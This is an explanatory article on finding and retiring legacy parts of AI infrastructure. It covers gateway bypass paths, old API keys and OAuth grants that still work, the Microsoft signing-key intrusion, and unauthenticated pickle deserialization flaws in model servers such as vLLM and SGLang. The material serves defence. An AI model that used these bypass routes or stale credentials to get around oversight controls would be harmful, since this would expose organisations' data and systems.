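# Finding and retiring legacy components in AI infrastructure

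## What a legacy component in an AI system is and why it stays running

A legacy component of an AI system is a model, server, job, interface or credential that still works after its replacement has arrived or its maintenance has ended. These components accumulate easily because organisations build AI systems in layers over many years and mostly add new layers without removing old ones. A legacy component often keeps its permission to read data or change other systems long after anyone last looked at it, and an attacker who takes it over gets that permission too.

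Age alone does not make a component legacy. In a chapter on how its engineers remove obsolete systems, Google gives the example of LaTeX, a typesetting program that has improved over decades and is old but not obsolete.

### The layers of a working system

"Layer" here means a layer of the whole system. A neural network also has layers, which are the successive steps of arithmetic inside a model, but they all belong to a single row of the table below. The model is a small part of the system. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) suggests that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest "glue code" that carries data into and out of general-purpose packages.

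The table lists the layers from the bottom up. Engineers say one layer "trusts" another when its builders assumed something about the layers below without adding a check. The right-hand column lists those assumptions.

| Layer | What it does | What its builders take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Provide processors, memory, disks and a network | The hardware works |
| Cluster scheduler | Places programs on machines and restarts them when they stop | Each machine runs what it receives and reports its state correctly |
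| Model server | Loads a model and answers requests to it | The network lets only friendly callers through |
| Model | Turns inputs into a score, a label or text | The server supplies inputs in the same form as in training |
| Data and feature jobs | Compute the model's inputs ("features") from raw records, or run the model over many records at once | A score from the model means what it meant last month |
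| Orchestrator | Calls the steps of a task in a set order | Each step returns current and correct results |
| Gateway | Checks and logs calls to models and tools | Every call comes through it |
| Agent platform | Runs agents, which plan their own steps and use tools for a person | The gateway stops whatever an agent may not do |

Few real systems are this tidy, and *The platform under the model* (2026) acknowledges that no one vendor or project supplies every part. Its publisher, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), oversees Kubernetes, the most common cluster scheduler. CNCF's *The great migration* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of organisations that host generative models use Kubernetes for some or all of the work of running them. CNCF surveys its own community, so the true share may be lower. The same article divides the platform's history into ordinary web services up to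 2020, data processing and generative models up to 2024, and agents from 2025, each building on the one before. A company that followed that path now runs all three kinds of work on the same machines.

The upper layers exist because the lower ones work with little context. According to *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026), model servers treat each call largely in isolation, and orchestrators set out a plan but have limited means to change it once an agent is running. This is why systems have a control layer, which is software that decides what the components beneath it may do. One form is a gateway, a service that an organisation intends all calls to models or tools to pass through, so that it can check and log them. Other forms include agent platforms and policy engines, which apply rules such as which team may use which model.

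Model servers rely heavily on the systems around them for security. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* state that the OpenVINO model server does not restrict access to its request interfaces, and recommend putting a proxy or load balancer in front of it. vLLM, a server for language models, can require a key, but only on certain web paths, and many other sensitive functions stay open without one. NVIDIA's *Secure deployment guidelines* for Dynamo, its software for running models across a cluster, place an authenticating gateway at the edge of the network and treat everything inside as trusted. Triton, NVIDIA's model server, can run behind a gateway or as a standalone process, and NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* make operators responsible for securing either setup. Operators also need to trust the model files they load. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for TorchServe, a server for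 models built with the PyTorch library, warns that the server executes any Python code contained in the model file.

### One claim, and one nightly job

A hypothetical insurer's staff settle claims with the help of an AI assistant. The agent platform and gateway date from 2026, the orchestrator from 2024, and the fraud-scoring model server from 2021. The insurer also runs a batch job from 2019, a program that processes a long list of records unattended every night.

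A customer reports water damage in her kitchen, and the agent platform starts an agent on behalf of the claims handler on duty. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls the handler the "originating principal", the person under whose authority the agent acts. A planner inside the agent chooses actions, and an executor carries them out with tools. The agent requests an assessment of the claim through the gateway, which checks that an agent acting for this handler may ask for one, logs the request and passes it to the orchestrator. The orchestrator fetches the policy and sends the claim number to the fraud model server. The server reads the customer's earlier claims from the claims database, computes the features, runs the model and returns a score. The score is low, so the agent drafts a settlement, the handler approves it, and the agent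 emails the customer from the handler's mailbox.

Several identities were involved there. A credential is a key, token, certificate or password that proves an identity. The model server reached the database under a service account, an identity that a program uses instead of a person. A program can get a service account without anyone deliberately choosing one. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, if nobody names an account for a pod (a group of programs that run together), Kubernetes assigns a default one, and the pod's programs can use credentials that Kubernetes mounts automatically. The agent reached the mailbox through an OAuth grant, a standing permission that lets one application act on an account held in another.

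Privileged access is permission to read sensitive data, change other systems or act with another identity. The fraud server has this access through its service account, which can read the claims database and write to the payments queue (the list of payouts waiting to go to the bank). It can write to the queue because its designers in 2021 wanted it to put suspicious payouts on hold.

The batch job starts at two in the morning. It is older than the model server, and in 2021 someone changed it to get its scores from that server. It collects the numbers of all open claims, sends them directly to the server's network address and saves the scores in a file on a shared drive. The server doesn't check who is calling, so the job gets its scores just as the orchestrator does. The gateway's log doesn't record any of this. Engineers can call the job's route a bypass path, which is a way to reach a protected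 resource without going through the control layer that should guard it.

A dependent is any person, program or job that still uses a component. The job and the orchestrator are both dependents of the server. The job has dependents of its own only if someone still opens that file, and nobody at the insurer knows whether anyone does. The job is a legacy component because the 2026 assistant, which scores every claim on arrival, has replaced it. The server is also a legacy component because its developers stopped updating it when they moved to the agent project. The orchestrator is not a legacy component, since its team still maintains it.

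### Deprecating, retiring and decommissioning

People use the words "deprecate", "retire", "decommission" and "contain" loosely, but the differences matter for security. Deprecating the fraud server means announcing that the insurer will withdraw it, while it keeps working as before. Retiring it means stopping it from serving its dependents. The server no longer returns scores, but its service account, which can write to the payments queue, may still exist, along with the model file and copies of customer data. Decommissioning the server means retiring it, removing its access, code and data, and confirming that they are gone. If the insurer still needs the server, it can contain the server, which means keeping it running with less access and fewer connections.

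Other sources define these terms differently. Google uses "deprecation" for the whole process from announcement to removal, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses "legacy" only for models and interfaces that no longer receive updates.

Google distinguishes compulsory deprecation, which usually has a deadline, from advisory deprecation, which has none. Its engineers found that putting a warning on an old system and doing nothing more slightly reduces new uses but rarely gets existing users to leave.

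### Why old components survive

The nightly job is an example of what Sculley and colleagues called "undeclared consumers" in 2015. A team makes a model's predictions widely available, through a live interface or in files and logs. Without access controls, engineers elsewhere start feeding those predictions into their own systems without telling anyone. The paper offers a plausible explanation, which is that engineers facing a deadline use the most convenient signal. The main concern at the time was maintenance. Any change to the model, even an improvement, could disrupt a program that the model's owners didn't know about, which made changes harder to make. Switching the model off carries an even greater risk of disruption.

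*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 studies, still lists undeclared consumers among its 31 types of technical debt (the later cost of earlier shortcuts), and now counts unauthorised exposure of data among their effects. In its illustrative example, which names no company, a marketing team reuses a model that sorts customer-support messages by sentiment without telling its owners. The team's reports go wrong when the owners change how the model splits text. The review cites only six sources for undeclared consumers, against 27 for poor data. Nobody seems to have measured how common undeclared consumers are, perhaps because the owners, by definition, do not know about them.

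Teams can rely on a legacy component without knowing it, even when their organization keeps good records. Google keeps its code in a single repository with a map of its dependencies, and some of its teams still do not know that they rely on an obsolete system. Its engineers cite Hyrum's Law, which holds that the more users a system has, the more likely some of them are to use it in ways nobody foresaw. An insurer with a 2019 script on a shared drive should expect to know less than Google does about who relies on its systems.

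A legacy component may also stay running because nobody takes on the work of removing it. Google describes projects whose owners have moved on to the successor and left the old system running in the hope that it will fade away, but it doesn't, and something critical still depends on it. Staff time spent on removal shows up in a budget, whereas the cost of leaving the system running is hard to see. TechTarget's *4 shutdown risks that complicate legacy modernization* similarly notes that, in business software generally, the replacement gets a sponsor, a budget and a timeline, while the shutdown becomes a pile of leftover tasks. The problem may be worse for AI systems because the people who build models often aren't the ones who run the clusters. Only 41% of professional AI developers identify as "cloud native", according to figures that CNCF quotes. When the fraud team leaves, the cluster's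 operators see a healthy process and have little way to tell what it is for.

Some old systems keep running because people still want them. A claims analyst who doubts the new assistant's score will look up last night's file from the old system. TechTarget sensibly separates two cases. If the old report keeps revealing errors or gaps in the new system, the new system is unfinished and the analyst is right to keep checking. If people merely find the old screen familiar, the habit only prolongs exposure to the old system's risks. The article gives no data on how often each case occurs. Someone has to ask the analyst what the file is for to tell them apart.

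Fear of an outage can stop a removal even after the organisation has set a date. Google's engineers ask how willing anyone would be to break the last remaining user when that user is infrastructure the whole company depends on. The fear is reasonable, but leaving a legacy component in place is also risky. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

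A component can also remain when nothing depends on it. Tukur and colleagues describe a feature-extraction toolkit that stays installed for months after it is replaced, until a scanner finds a critical flaw in it. It stays because nobody is responsible for removing it, even though nobody uses it or is afraid to remove it.

A legacy component may also stay running because managers believe a new gateway already governs everything beneath it. Architecture diagrams encourage this belief. In NVIDIA's design for Dynamo, the gateway is the only way in for outside clients, but the insurer's batch job runs inside the cluster. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* begins with a list of agents, the tools and connectors they use, the people or programs they act for, and the databases and other systems of record they work on. The list omits scheduled jobs that reach the same records without an agent.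 The insurer's gateway can check only the calls that reach it, and when the company installed it in 2026, nobody rewrote the 2019 batch job to send its calls through the gateway.

### Rented and self-hosted models

How long a model stays running also depends on who owns the machines it runs on. An organisation that rents a model sends requests to a provider, which decides when to shut the model down. OpenAI lists each of its models as active, deprecated or shut down. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants and image models, while a preview model may get as little as two weeks. The GPT-5 version of 7 August 2025 has a shutdown date of 11 December 2026, six months after the notice and sixteen after the version's own date. The 2024 versions of GPT-4o have three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, which is shorter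 than the general rule suggests. OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions on the same day as the model they derive from. After that date, the standard interface refuses requests, and any application that still sends them fails. Some customers may be able to keep a model beyond its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

A self-hosted model, which an organisation runs on machines it controls, has no such date. It can keep running after its software loses its maintainers. PyTorch no longer maintains TorchServe and plans no security patches, but existing releases remain available. PyTorch also notes that TorchServe "now" requires callers to present a token by default, which implies that earlier releases did not, so an operator who never upgraded presumably still has the old setting. Text Generation Inference, a server for language models, is in maintenance mode. In its *Text Generation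 Inference* documentation, Hugging Face promises minor fixes and recommends other servers, including vLLM. Neither notice shuts down servers that are already running. If the insurer's fraud server crashes tonight, the cluster scheduler will restart it, and will keep doing so after each crash until someone changes its instructions.

Renting a model can still leave a legacy component behind. The provider shuts the model down on a set date, but the API key the insurer used to call it belongs to the insurer's account and keeps working afterward.

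## Old keys, tokens and permissions that still work

Like the insurer's leftover API key, any key or permission stays valid until somebody revokes it or it expires, which may never happen. The people who shut down a system often can't revoke the credentials it used. A forgotten credential may also gain access to things that did not exist when it was created.

Old keys and permissions have remained valid at large technology companies. Google keys that developers had published for use with maps turned out to work for an AI service too. An attacker got into the hosting company Vercel through a permission that an employee had given an AI tool. Microsoft kept accepting a signing key more than two years after its planned withdrawal date.

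### Map keys that could call Gemini

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so the provider knows which account to charge. Google Cloud customers sort their services into projects, and each key belongs to one project. For over a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps and Firebase (its toolkit for building apps) were not secrets. For Maps, it instructed developers to paste the key into the web page, where any visitor can read it. This advice was reasonable as long as the key did little more than identify a project for billing.

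Google then opened its Gemini models to developers and accepted the same kind of key for them. In February 2026, Joe Leon of Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked credentials, described the consequence in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*.

Suppose the insurer put a map of approved repair firms on its website in 2020. The developer left the map's key unrestricted, which was the default, so it worked for every service switched on in its project. In 2025 a colleague switches on Gemini in the same project to test a prototype. The key in the map page now works for Gemini too, although nobody has edited the key or the page, and Google sends no warning. An attacker can copy the key from the page source and use it to read files that the insurer has uploaded to Gemini, run up charges on the insurer's account, or exhaust its quota so its own application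 stops working.

To find out how common this was, Leon searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web pages and their code. He found 2,863 live keys that could reach Gemini. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google. Leon confirmed from old copies in the Internet Archive that one of Google's keys had been in the public page of a Google product since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. When he used that key to request the list of available models from Gemini, he got the list.

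That test shows that an old key could gain new power. Leon counted 2,863 keys that worked. He did not report how many had been abused or how many of the projects held private files. He published a dated history only for the Google key, so some of the others may be newer keys that somebody carelessly pasted into a page. But one crawl of the web also misses many keys. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* (2026) cites a scan of 250,000 mobile apps by the security firm Quokka, which found more than 35,000 different Google keys in the apps' code. Quokka counted all Google keys, whether or not Gemini would have accepted them.

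A later Truffle Security scan of public code on GitHub found 69,041 live Google keys with access to Gemini, according to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*. Half of those keys leaked in February 2025 or later, when Gemini was already available, so many of their owners probably made them for Gemini and published them by accident. Even so, Google made such accidents more likely by using the same format for Gemini keys and harmless Maps keys. GitHub normally blocks code that contains a recognisable secret, but it cannot tell the two kinds of key apart because they start with the same characters.

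Leon reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. That reply has some merit, since each key did what its settings allowed and its owner could have restricted it. Leon objected that the developer had followed Google's instructions when publishing the key, and that the key became dangerous only afterwards. This seems the better argument, because in 2020 the insurer's developer had no reason to guard against a service that did not exist. In early December, after Leon sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report from a customer issue to a bug. In January 2026 it reclassified the report again as a privilege escalation, meaning that a caller could get more access than anyone had meant to give.

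Google fixed the problem in stages. In December it began blocking the exposed keys it knew about from accessing Gemini. From 7 May 2026, according to Google's documentation, Gemini blocked long-dormant unrestricted keys. On 19 June it stopped accepting any unrestricted key, as Google (2026) announced on its developer forum. The June change closed the route Leon had found, because an old unrestricted map key no longer gains access when somebody switches on Gemini. It did not affect keys whose owners had explicitly allowed them to call Gemini, including any on public pages.

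In the last stage, Google planned to refuse all of its older "standard" keys in September 2026 and accept only "auth keys", each of which it ties to a service account and limits to Gemini by default. It is unclear whether it did so on time. On 7 September its documentation still described the refusal as a future step. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide dated 29 November that draws on Google's documentation, mentions the refusal of unrestricted keys but not of all standard keys. This omission is weak evidence that Google missed the deadline, because a guide for people with exposed keys would have good reason to mention that every standard key had stopped working. An operator who still has a standard key should send a test request with it rather than assume that Google has disabled it.

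The new keys also have drawbacks. Jorge_Barros (2026), a developer on Google's forum, reported that Gemini rejected every new-style key he generated, and Google replied that its AI Studio site no longer issued old-style keys. Google also notes that requests made with auth keys do not appear in the usage figures for the service account behind them. An administrator who uses those figures to find abandoned accounts could therefore delete one that is still in use.

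Some evidence suggests that people abused exposed keys before the fix. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays reports from several developers, including one of $82,000 in charges within 48 hours and another of $1 million. The reports come from the victims themselves, and Truffle Security has an interest in the subject. It also isn't clear which keys were old map keys and which their owners had made for Gemini.

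### A permission that an employee gave to an AI tool

An OAuth grant can cause similar trouble without anyone publishing anything. When a user connects an application to a Google account, Google asks the user to approve the permissions the application wants. Google then issues a token, which the application stores and presents each time it acts on the account. The application never learns the user's password, which is an advantage, but anyone who copies the token can also act on the account without the password. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) points out that such tokens survive a password change, often give access to email and documents, and are rarely reviewed after approval.

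In June 2025 Context.ai, a company that builds software for AI agents, released the AI Office Suite. Its agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All", according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but Vercel's settings apparently let an employee give a consumer product broad access to the company's Google Workspace (Google's email and office software for businesses).

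Around February 2026, malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole the employee's credentials. In March, an attacker used them to enter the company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and copy users' OAuth tokens. With one of those tokens, the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then reached Vercel's internal systems. Neither company has explained that last step in detail.

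Once inside, the attacker went through customers' environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, where developers often store database passwords and API keys. Vercel (2026) says in its security bulletin that the attacker listed and decrypted variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Customers had to mark each variable themselves, and Trend Micro argues that few people use opt-in safeguards like this. A permission for a slide-making tool therefore exposed the passwords of companies that had no dealings with Context.ai. Vercel says the attack affected a "limited subset" of customers, plus a small number of accounts that it found later.

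The dates suggest that the product was still running, not abandoned, when the attacker copied the tokens. Context.ai says that it closed the AWS environment and hosting service "to fully deprecate" the product after it discovered the break-in in March 2026, and that the attacker stole the tokens before the closure. The word "fully" could mean that the company had begun winding the product down earlier, but Context.ai gives no earlier date. Closing the servers in March stopped the product altogether, so it counts as a retirement.

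Context.ai retired the product without knowing that someone had copied its users' tokens, and learned of the theft from Vercel in April. Closing its servers could not cancel the permissions users had given in their Google accounts, because Google stores them. On 19 April Vercel was still urging administrators everywhere to check for the Context.ai application immediately, and warned that the theft might affect the application's hundreds of users across many organisations.

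It is less certain that the attacker used the Vercel employee's token after the product closed. Trend Micro places the takeover of the Google account in March and the search through Vercel's systems in March and April. If so, part of the intrusion came after the closure, although by then the attacker may have had other ways in. Trend Micro's first timeline put the start of the compromise in June 2024 and its length at 22 months. On 21 April the company corrected the length to about two months, so early accounts of the case may repeat the earlier figures.

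The attacker who broke into Vercel found passwords and keys there. A database password keeps working after its owner deletes the Vercel project that used it, so Vercel told customers to replace exposed secrets before deleting projects. It did not close the incident until 16 October 2026. One customer said OpenAI warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the break-in, that a key he had stored only at Vercel had leaked. Nobody has confirmed his account. If it is accurate, at least one stolen key was circulating before Vercel's customers had any reason to change theirs.

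The insurer's assistant uses the same kind of grant to email customers from claims handlers' mailboxes. If the insurer replaces the agent platform in a few years and wipes the old platform's servers, the mail provider will still have a valid permission on record for every handler who ever connected a mailbox.

### A signing key that Microsoft meant to retire in 2021

A stolen signing key can give access to every user's account, while a stolen OAuth token gives access to only one. When someone logs in to an email service, the provider's identity system issues a token identifying the person and signs it with a secret key. The mail servers check the signature and let the person in. Anyone who has the key can forge a token for any user, and the servers will accept it.

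In 2016 Microsoft created a key of this kind for consumer accounts, such as those used for personal email. It planned to retire the key in March 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major security incidents, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft postponed the retirement because of unforeseen problems while it was strengthening its consumer key systems.

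Microsoft had also stopped replacing such keys. Rotating a credential means replacing it and no longer accepting the old one. Microsoft had automated rotation for business accounts and planned to do the same for consumer accounts, but in the meantime its staff rotated the consumer keys by hand, and not often. Microsoft stopped the manual rotation in 2021 after it caused a major cloud outage. Nothing alerted the responsible teams to the age of the keys still in use, so the 2016 key remained valid.

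In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the Board links to the Chinese government, used the key to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer mailboxes. But at customers' request Microsoft had set up a common service that listed the valid signing keys for both consumer and business accounts, and it had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds apart. As a result, business mail servers accepted tokens signed with the old consumer key, which, like the Google map keys, gave access that nobody had intended.

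The group could now read almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. It broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion when the State Department detected it on 15 June 2023, with the help of an alert its own staff had written. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence.

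If Microsoft had kept to its date in 2021, tokens forged with this key in 2023 would have failed. Fairly direct evidence for this came in late June, when Microsoft invalidated the key and almost immediately saw the group turn to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. But keeping to the date might not have kept the group out altogether. Rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful but does not prevent theft, and a group that could steal the 2016 key might have been able to steal its successor. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key and still did not know when the Cyber Safety Review Board reported. Microsoft had publicly named a crash dump (a file saved when a computer fails) as the most probable source, then conceded that it had found no crash dump containing the key.

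Retiring a key also involves making systems reject it, because a stolen copy can still work after the owner stops using the key. By 2023 Microsoft's own systems were no longer supposed to sign new tokens with the 2016 key, but a thief with a copy could still use it because the mail servers accepted its signature. Similarly, if the insurer's engineers give the fraud server a new database password but leave the 2021 password valid, anyone who copied the old one can still read the claims.

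### How often organisations replace machine credentials

Microsoft's fear of another outage seems to be common. In March 2026 the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, published a survey that covered credentials belonging to programs. Only 8% of organisations rotate more than three-quarters of these credentials every 90 days (SANS Institute, *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event*, 2026), and 59% rotate fewer than half of them each quarter (Greene, *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, 2026). The usual reason is fear that a change will break a service account and cause downtime, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* (2026).

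Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* (2026) reports that the survey covered more than 500 security professionals, 15% of whom did not know their organisation's rotation rate. ("NHIs" are non-human identities, such as service accounts.) About 85% of respondents were in the United States, and the largest group worked at organisations with 100 to 1,000 employees. Sponsors paid for the work, but SANS says they had no part in the design or analysis. The answers are also estimates, and respondents may not have an inventory of their machine credentials to check them against.

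Press coverage has favoured the more dramatic claim that 92% of organisations fail to rotate machine credentials on a 90-day cycle. SANS's own wording is that 92% fail to rotate "the majority" of them. Its summaries do not quote the survey question, but the 92% appears to be everyone outside the top 8%. If so, it includes the 15% who did not know and, if the published answers do not overlap, roughly 18% who rotate between half and three-quarters of their credentials, which is a majority. The 8% and 59% figures are safer to use.

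None of these figures measures breaches. In the same survey, 55% of organisations reported at least one identity attack in the past year that led to unauthorised access, but SANS does not establish a connection between those attacks and the figures above. The attack methods it lists are phishing, compromised browsers, repeated login prompts that wear a user down, and stolen login sessions, and most of these target people. An old credential that nobody rotates does leave an organisation exposed, and how badly depends on what the credential can reach and whether anyone else has a copy.

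Tests of leaked keys give firmer evidence than survey answers, but they cover a narrower group. On 10 August 2026, researchers rechecked 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public over the previous four years. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that 88% still worked, and that the median working key was five years old and had never been rotated. The 768 keys in the title belonged to companies and gave full control of their AWS accounts. The scan of GitHub code that Cybernews describes found 543,699 working credentials of many kinds, which had been public for a median of more than two years.

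The 88% rate applies only to leaked AWS keys that the researchers had collected with their scanners and then rechecked. The sample probably excludes keys that were revoked within hours of leaking. The researchers also tested whether the keys worked, not whether an intruder had used them. But these keys were already public, which gave their owners a strong reason to replace them, and most had not. Owners have less reason to replace old keys that, as far as they know, have never leaked.

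The number of such credentials is growing. In the SANS survey, 76% of organisations reported an increase in non-human identities, and 73% were deploying AI agents or automations that need credentials. No single control over those agents, such as human approval or an audit trail, was in use at more than 40% of organisations.

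## Old software and interfaces beneath newer controls

The insurer would still be running old programs even if it revoked every old key. Its 2026 gateway gets regular patches, but these change only the gateway's code, and the fraud server beneath it still runs code from 2021. Anyone inside the network who can connect directly to that server, as the nightly job does, can exploit a flaw in it without the gateway stopping or recording the attack.

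Allowing only the gateway and the orchestrator to connect to the server over the network would help a good deal, but it wouldn't remove the flaw. A gateway forwards any request its rules allow, including one that triggers a fault in the software behind it. Model servers also exchange messages among their own processes over separate connections that don't pass through a gateway for user requests. Since 2024, security researchers have found a series of serious flaws in those connections.

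### A flaw that spread by copying

A large model may need several processors or machines, so a model server often consists of several programs that send each other messages. Some popular servers did this with ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages, and pickle, Python's built-in tool for converting objects in memory to bytes and back. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that pickled data includes instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out as it reads them. This is convenient when both programs are trusted, but it also lets anyone who can send the server a message choose instructions that the server will run with its own permissions. Inspecting the object afterwards doesn't protect the server, because the instructions have already run.

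In 2024 the company Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models, unpickled messages from an unauthenticated network connection. Meta switched to JSON, a format that holds only data, that October. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that Oligo then found the same pattern in five other model servers: vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve.

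Lumelsky attributes the flaws to developers copying code from one project to the next. The evidence is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file opens with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM. Modular borrowed from both projects for its server. Lumelsky doesn't show anyone copying from Meta, whose flaw was simply the first that Oligo found, although The Hacker News calls it the root cause of the whole series. He also doesn't name a source for NVIDIA's code. Some developers may well have made the mistake independently, since ZeroMQ's Python library has a ready-made function that unpickles any data it receives, and documentation rarely warns against using it.

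A copied file doesn't receive later fixes to the original. When a flaw is fixed in vLLM, operators can't assume that it is also fixed in servers that copied code from vLLM.

Oligo sells a product that detects this kind of attack, so it has a reason to present the problem as widespread. There is little doubt about the flaws themselves, because most of the maintainers acknowledged them and changed their code. Lumelsky's claim that thousands of ZeroMQ connections are open to the internet is weaker evidence. Many kinds of programs use ZeroMQ, and he says only that some of the connections clearly belonged to working model servers.

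| Project | What its maintainers did | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON | Fixed in October 2024 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Added a check that the sender holds a shared secret | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format | Fixed in June 2025 |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine the default and left the old one unrepaired | Later versions no longer contain the old engine |
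| SGLang | Made partial fixes | Similar flaws without a patch on 30 July 2026 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | Had not patched it by November 2025 | Code last changed in January 2026, fix unconfirmed |

### vLLM left its old engine unrepaired

Lumelsky lists vLLM's flaw as fixed, but according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix it. A CVE number identifies one publicly known flaw, so that vendors and scanning tools can refer to the same one. This flaw was in V0, the older of vLLM's two engines, which are the parts of the server that run the model. Repairing V0 would have required invasive changes, and vLLM had already made the newer V1 engine, which did not have the flaw, the default in version 0.8.0. The maintainers advised anyone still using V0 in the affected way to keep it on a secure network.

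That was a defensible decision. The flaw affected only installations that split one model across several machines, which the maintainers thought uncommon. There, the secondary machines unpickled messages from the primary one, so the most likely attacker was someone who already controlled the primary machine or could redirect traffic on the local network. OpenCVE also listed the probability of exploitation as below 1% and did not include the flaw among those attackers are known to have used.

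The decision left some operators with a flaw that would never be patched. Teams that had stayed on an old version, or had turned V0 back on, had to move to V1 to get rid of it. vLLM later deleted V0 from its code, but that affects only people who upgrade. Amazon's cloud business supported its own V0-based versions of vLLM for its AI chips until 26 February 2026, as announced in AWS Neuron's *Neuron no longer supports vLLM V0 starting with Neuron 2.28* (2026).

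### SGLang and Sarathi-Serve

SGLang's maintainers have had more trouble getting rid of pickle. In February 2026 Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, which also sells security software, reported two more places where SGLang unpickled network messages from anyone who could connect. He counted more than 20 uses of pickle's loading function in the code. One of the two vulnerable modules was new code dating from 5 November 2025, a year after Meta's fix and about a week before Lumelsky published. Neither flaw exposed operators who served only text with the default settings, because both were in optional features.

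Orca's analysis of CERT/CC's draft patch for SGLang shows how an old mechanism can survive under a new one. The patch made SGLang try the safer msgpack format first, but fall back to pickle so that older parts of the system could keep working. A malicious pickled message would fail the first attempt and then be passed to pickle. The patch's other change stopped remote attacks by making the server accept these messages only from its own machine. Orca wrote that no official fix existed, but CERT/CC has since recorded that SGLang 0.5.10 addresses both flaws.

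CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published on 16 July, covers the same kind of flaw in a backup feature for very large models. Two weeks later, CERT/CC announced six more flaws, most of which an attacker could exploit without logging in. One allowed attackers to bypass a filter that SGLang had placed in front of pickle, because the filter's list of forbidden operations was incomplete.

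CERT/CC had no patches for the July flaws in SGLang and got no answer from the maintainers. The maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack, but pickle remained on by default for internal messages. Anyone running SGLang should check whether a release after July 2026 fixes these flaws. Until a fix is available, CERT/CC recommends turning off pickle for internal messages, disabling unused features and blocking access to the server from untrusted networks.

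Sarathi-Serve is a smaller case, but it is harder to determine whether it is still vulnerable. Microsoft's *Sarathi-Serve* page describes it as a research prototype, so probably few companies run it for customers. Lumelsky found it still vulnerable in November 2025. ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to Sarathi-Serve's code to 8 January 2026, but an operator would have to read the code to find out whether that change removed the flaw. A vulnerability scanner probably won't help, since scanners mostly compare installed software with lists of CVE numbers, and Lumelsky gives none for Sarathi-Serve.

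### Servers without maintainers

Unlike SGLang, TorchServe has no developers who may release a fix, because PyTorch no longer maintains it. By September 2026, ecosyste.ms listed its code repository as archived, which on GitHub means it is read-only unless the owner unarchives it.

People have kept installing TorchServe anyway. Cloudsmith, a company that distributes software packages, showed 28,825 downloads a week in December 2025. This suggests that TorchServe was still part of many companies' routine builds, although the number of servers running it is unclear because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. The same listing showed no active CVEs, which may only mean that nobody has reported a flaw in that version yet, but an operator could easily mistake it for evidence that the software is safe.

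Suppose the insurer's fraud server runs on TorchServe. The security team patches the gateway every month, and its reports show that every supported product is up to date. TorchServe no longer gets patches, so a report that counts missing patches will show nothing wrong with the fraud server.

### How many model servers are open to the internet

The best counts of exposed model servers are for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. Ollama is not a legacy component, and by default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. But it doesn't require a login, so anyone can use it once an operator opens it to the internet.

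Estimates of the number of exposed servers range from under 8,000 to 175,000, mostly because researchers count in different ways. The largest comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, and Censys, which scans the internet. According to IT-Administrator's *175.000 Ollama-Instanzen frei zugänglich*, the researchers made 7.2 million observations over almost ten months and found about 175,000 different hosts in 130 countries. Most appeared only briefly, and about 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the activity.

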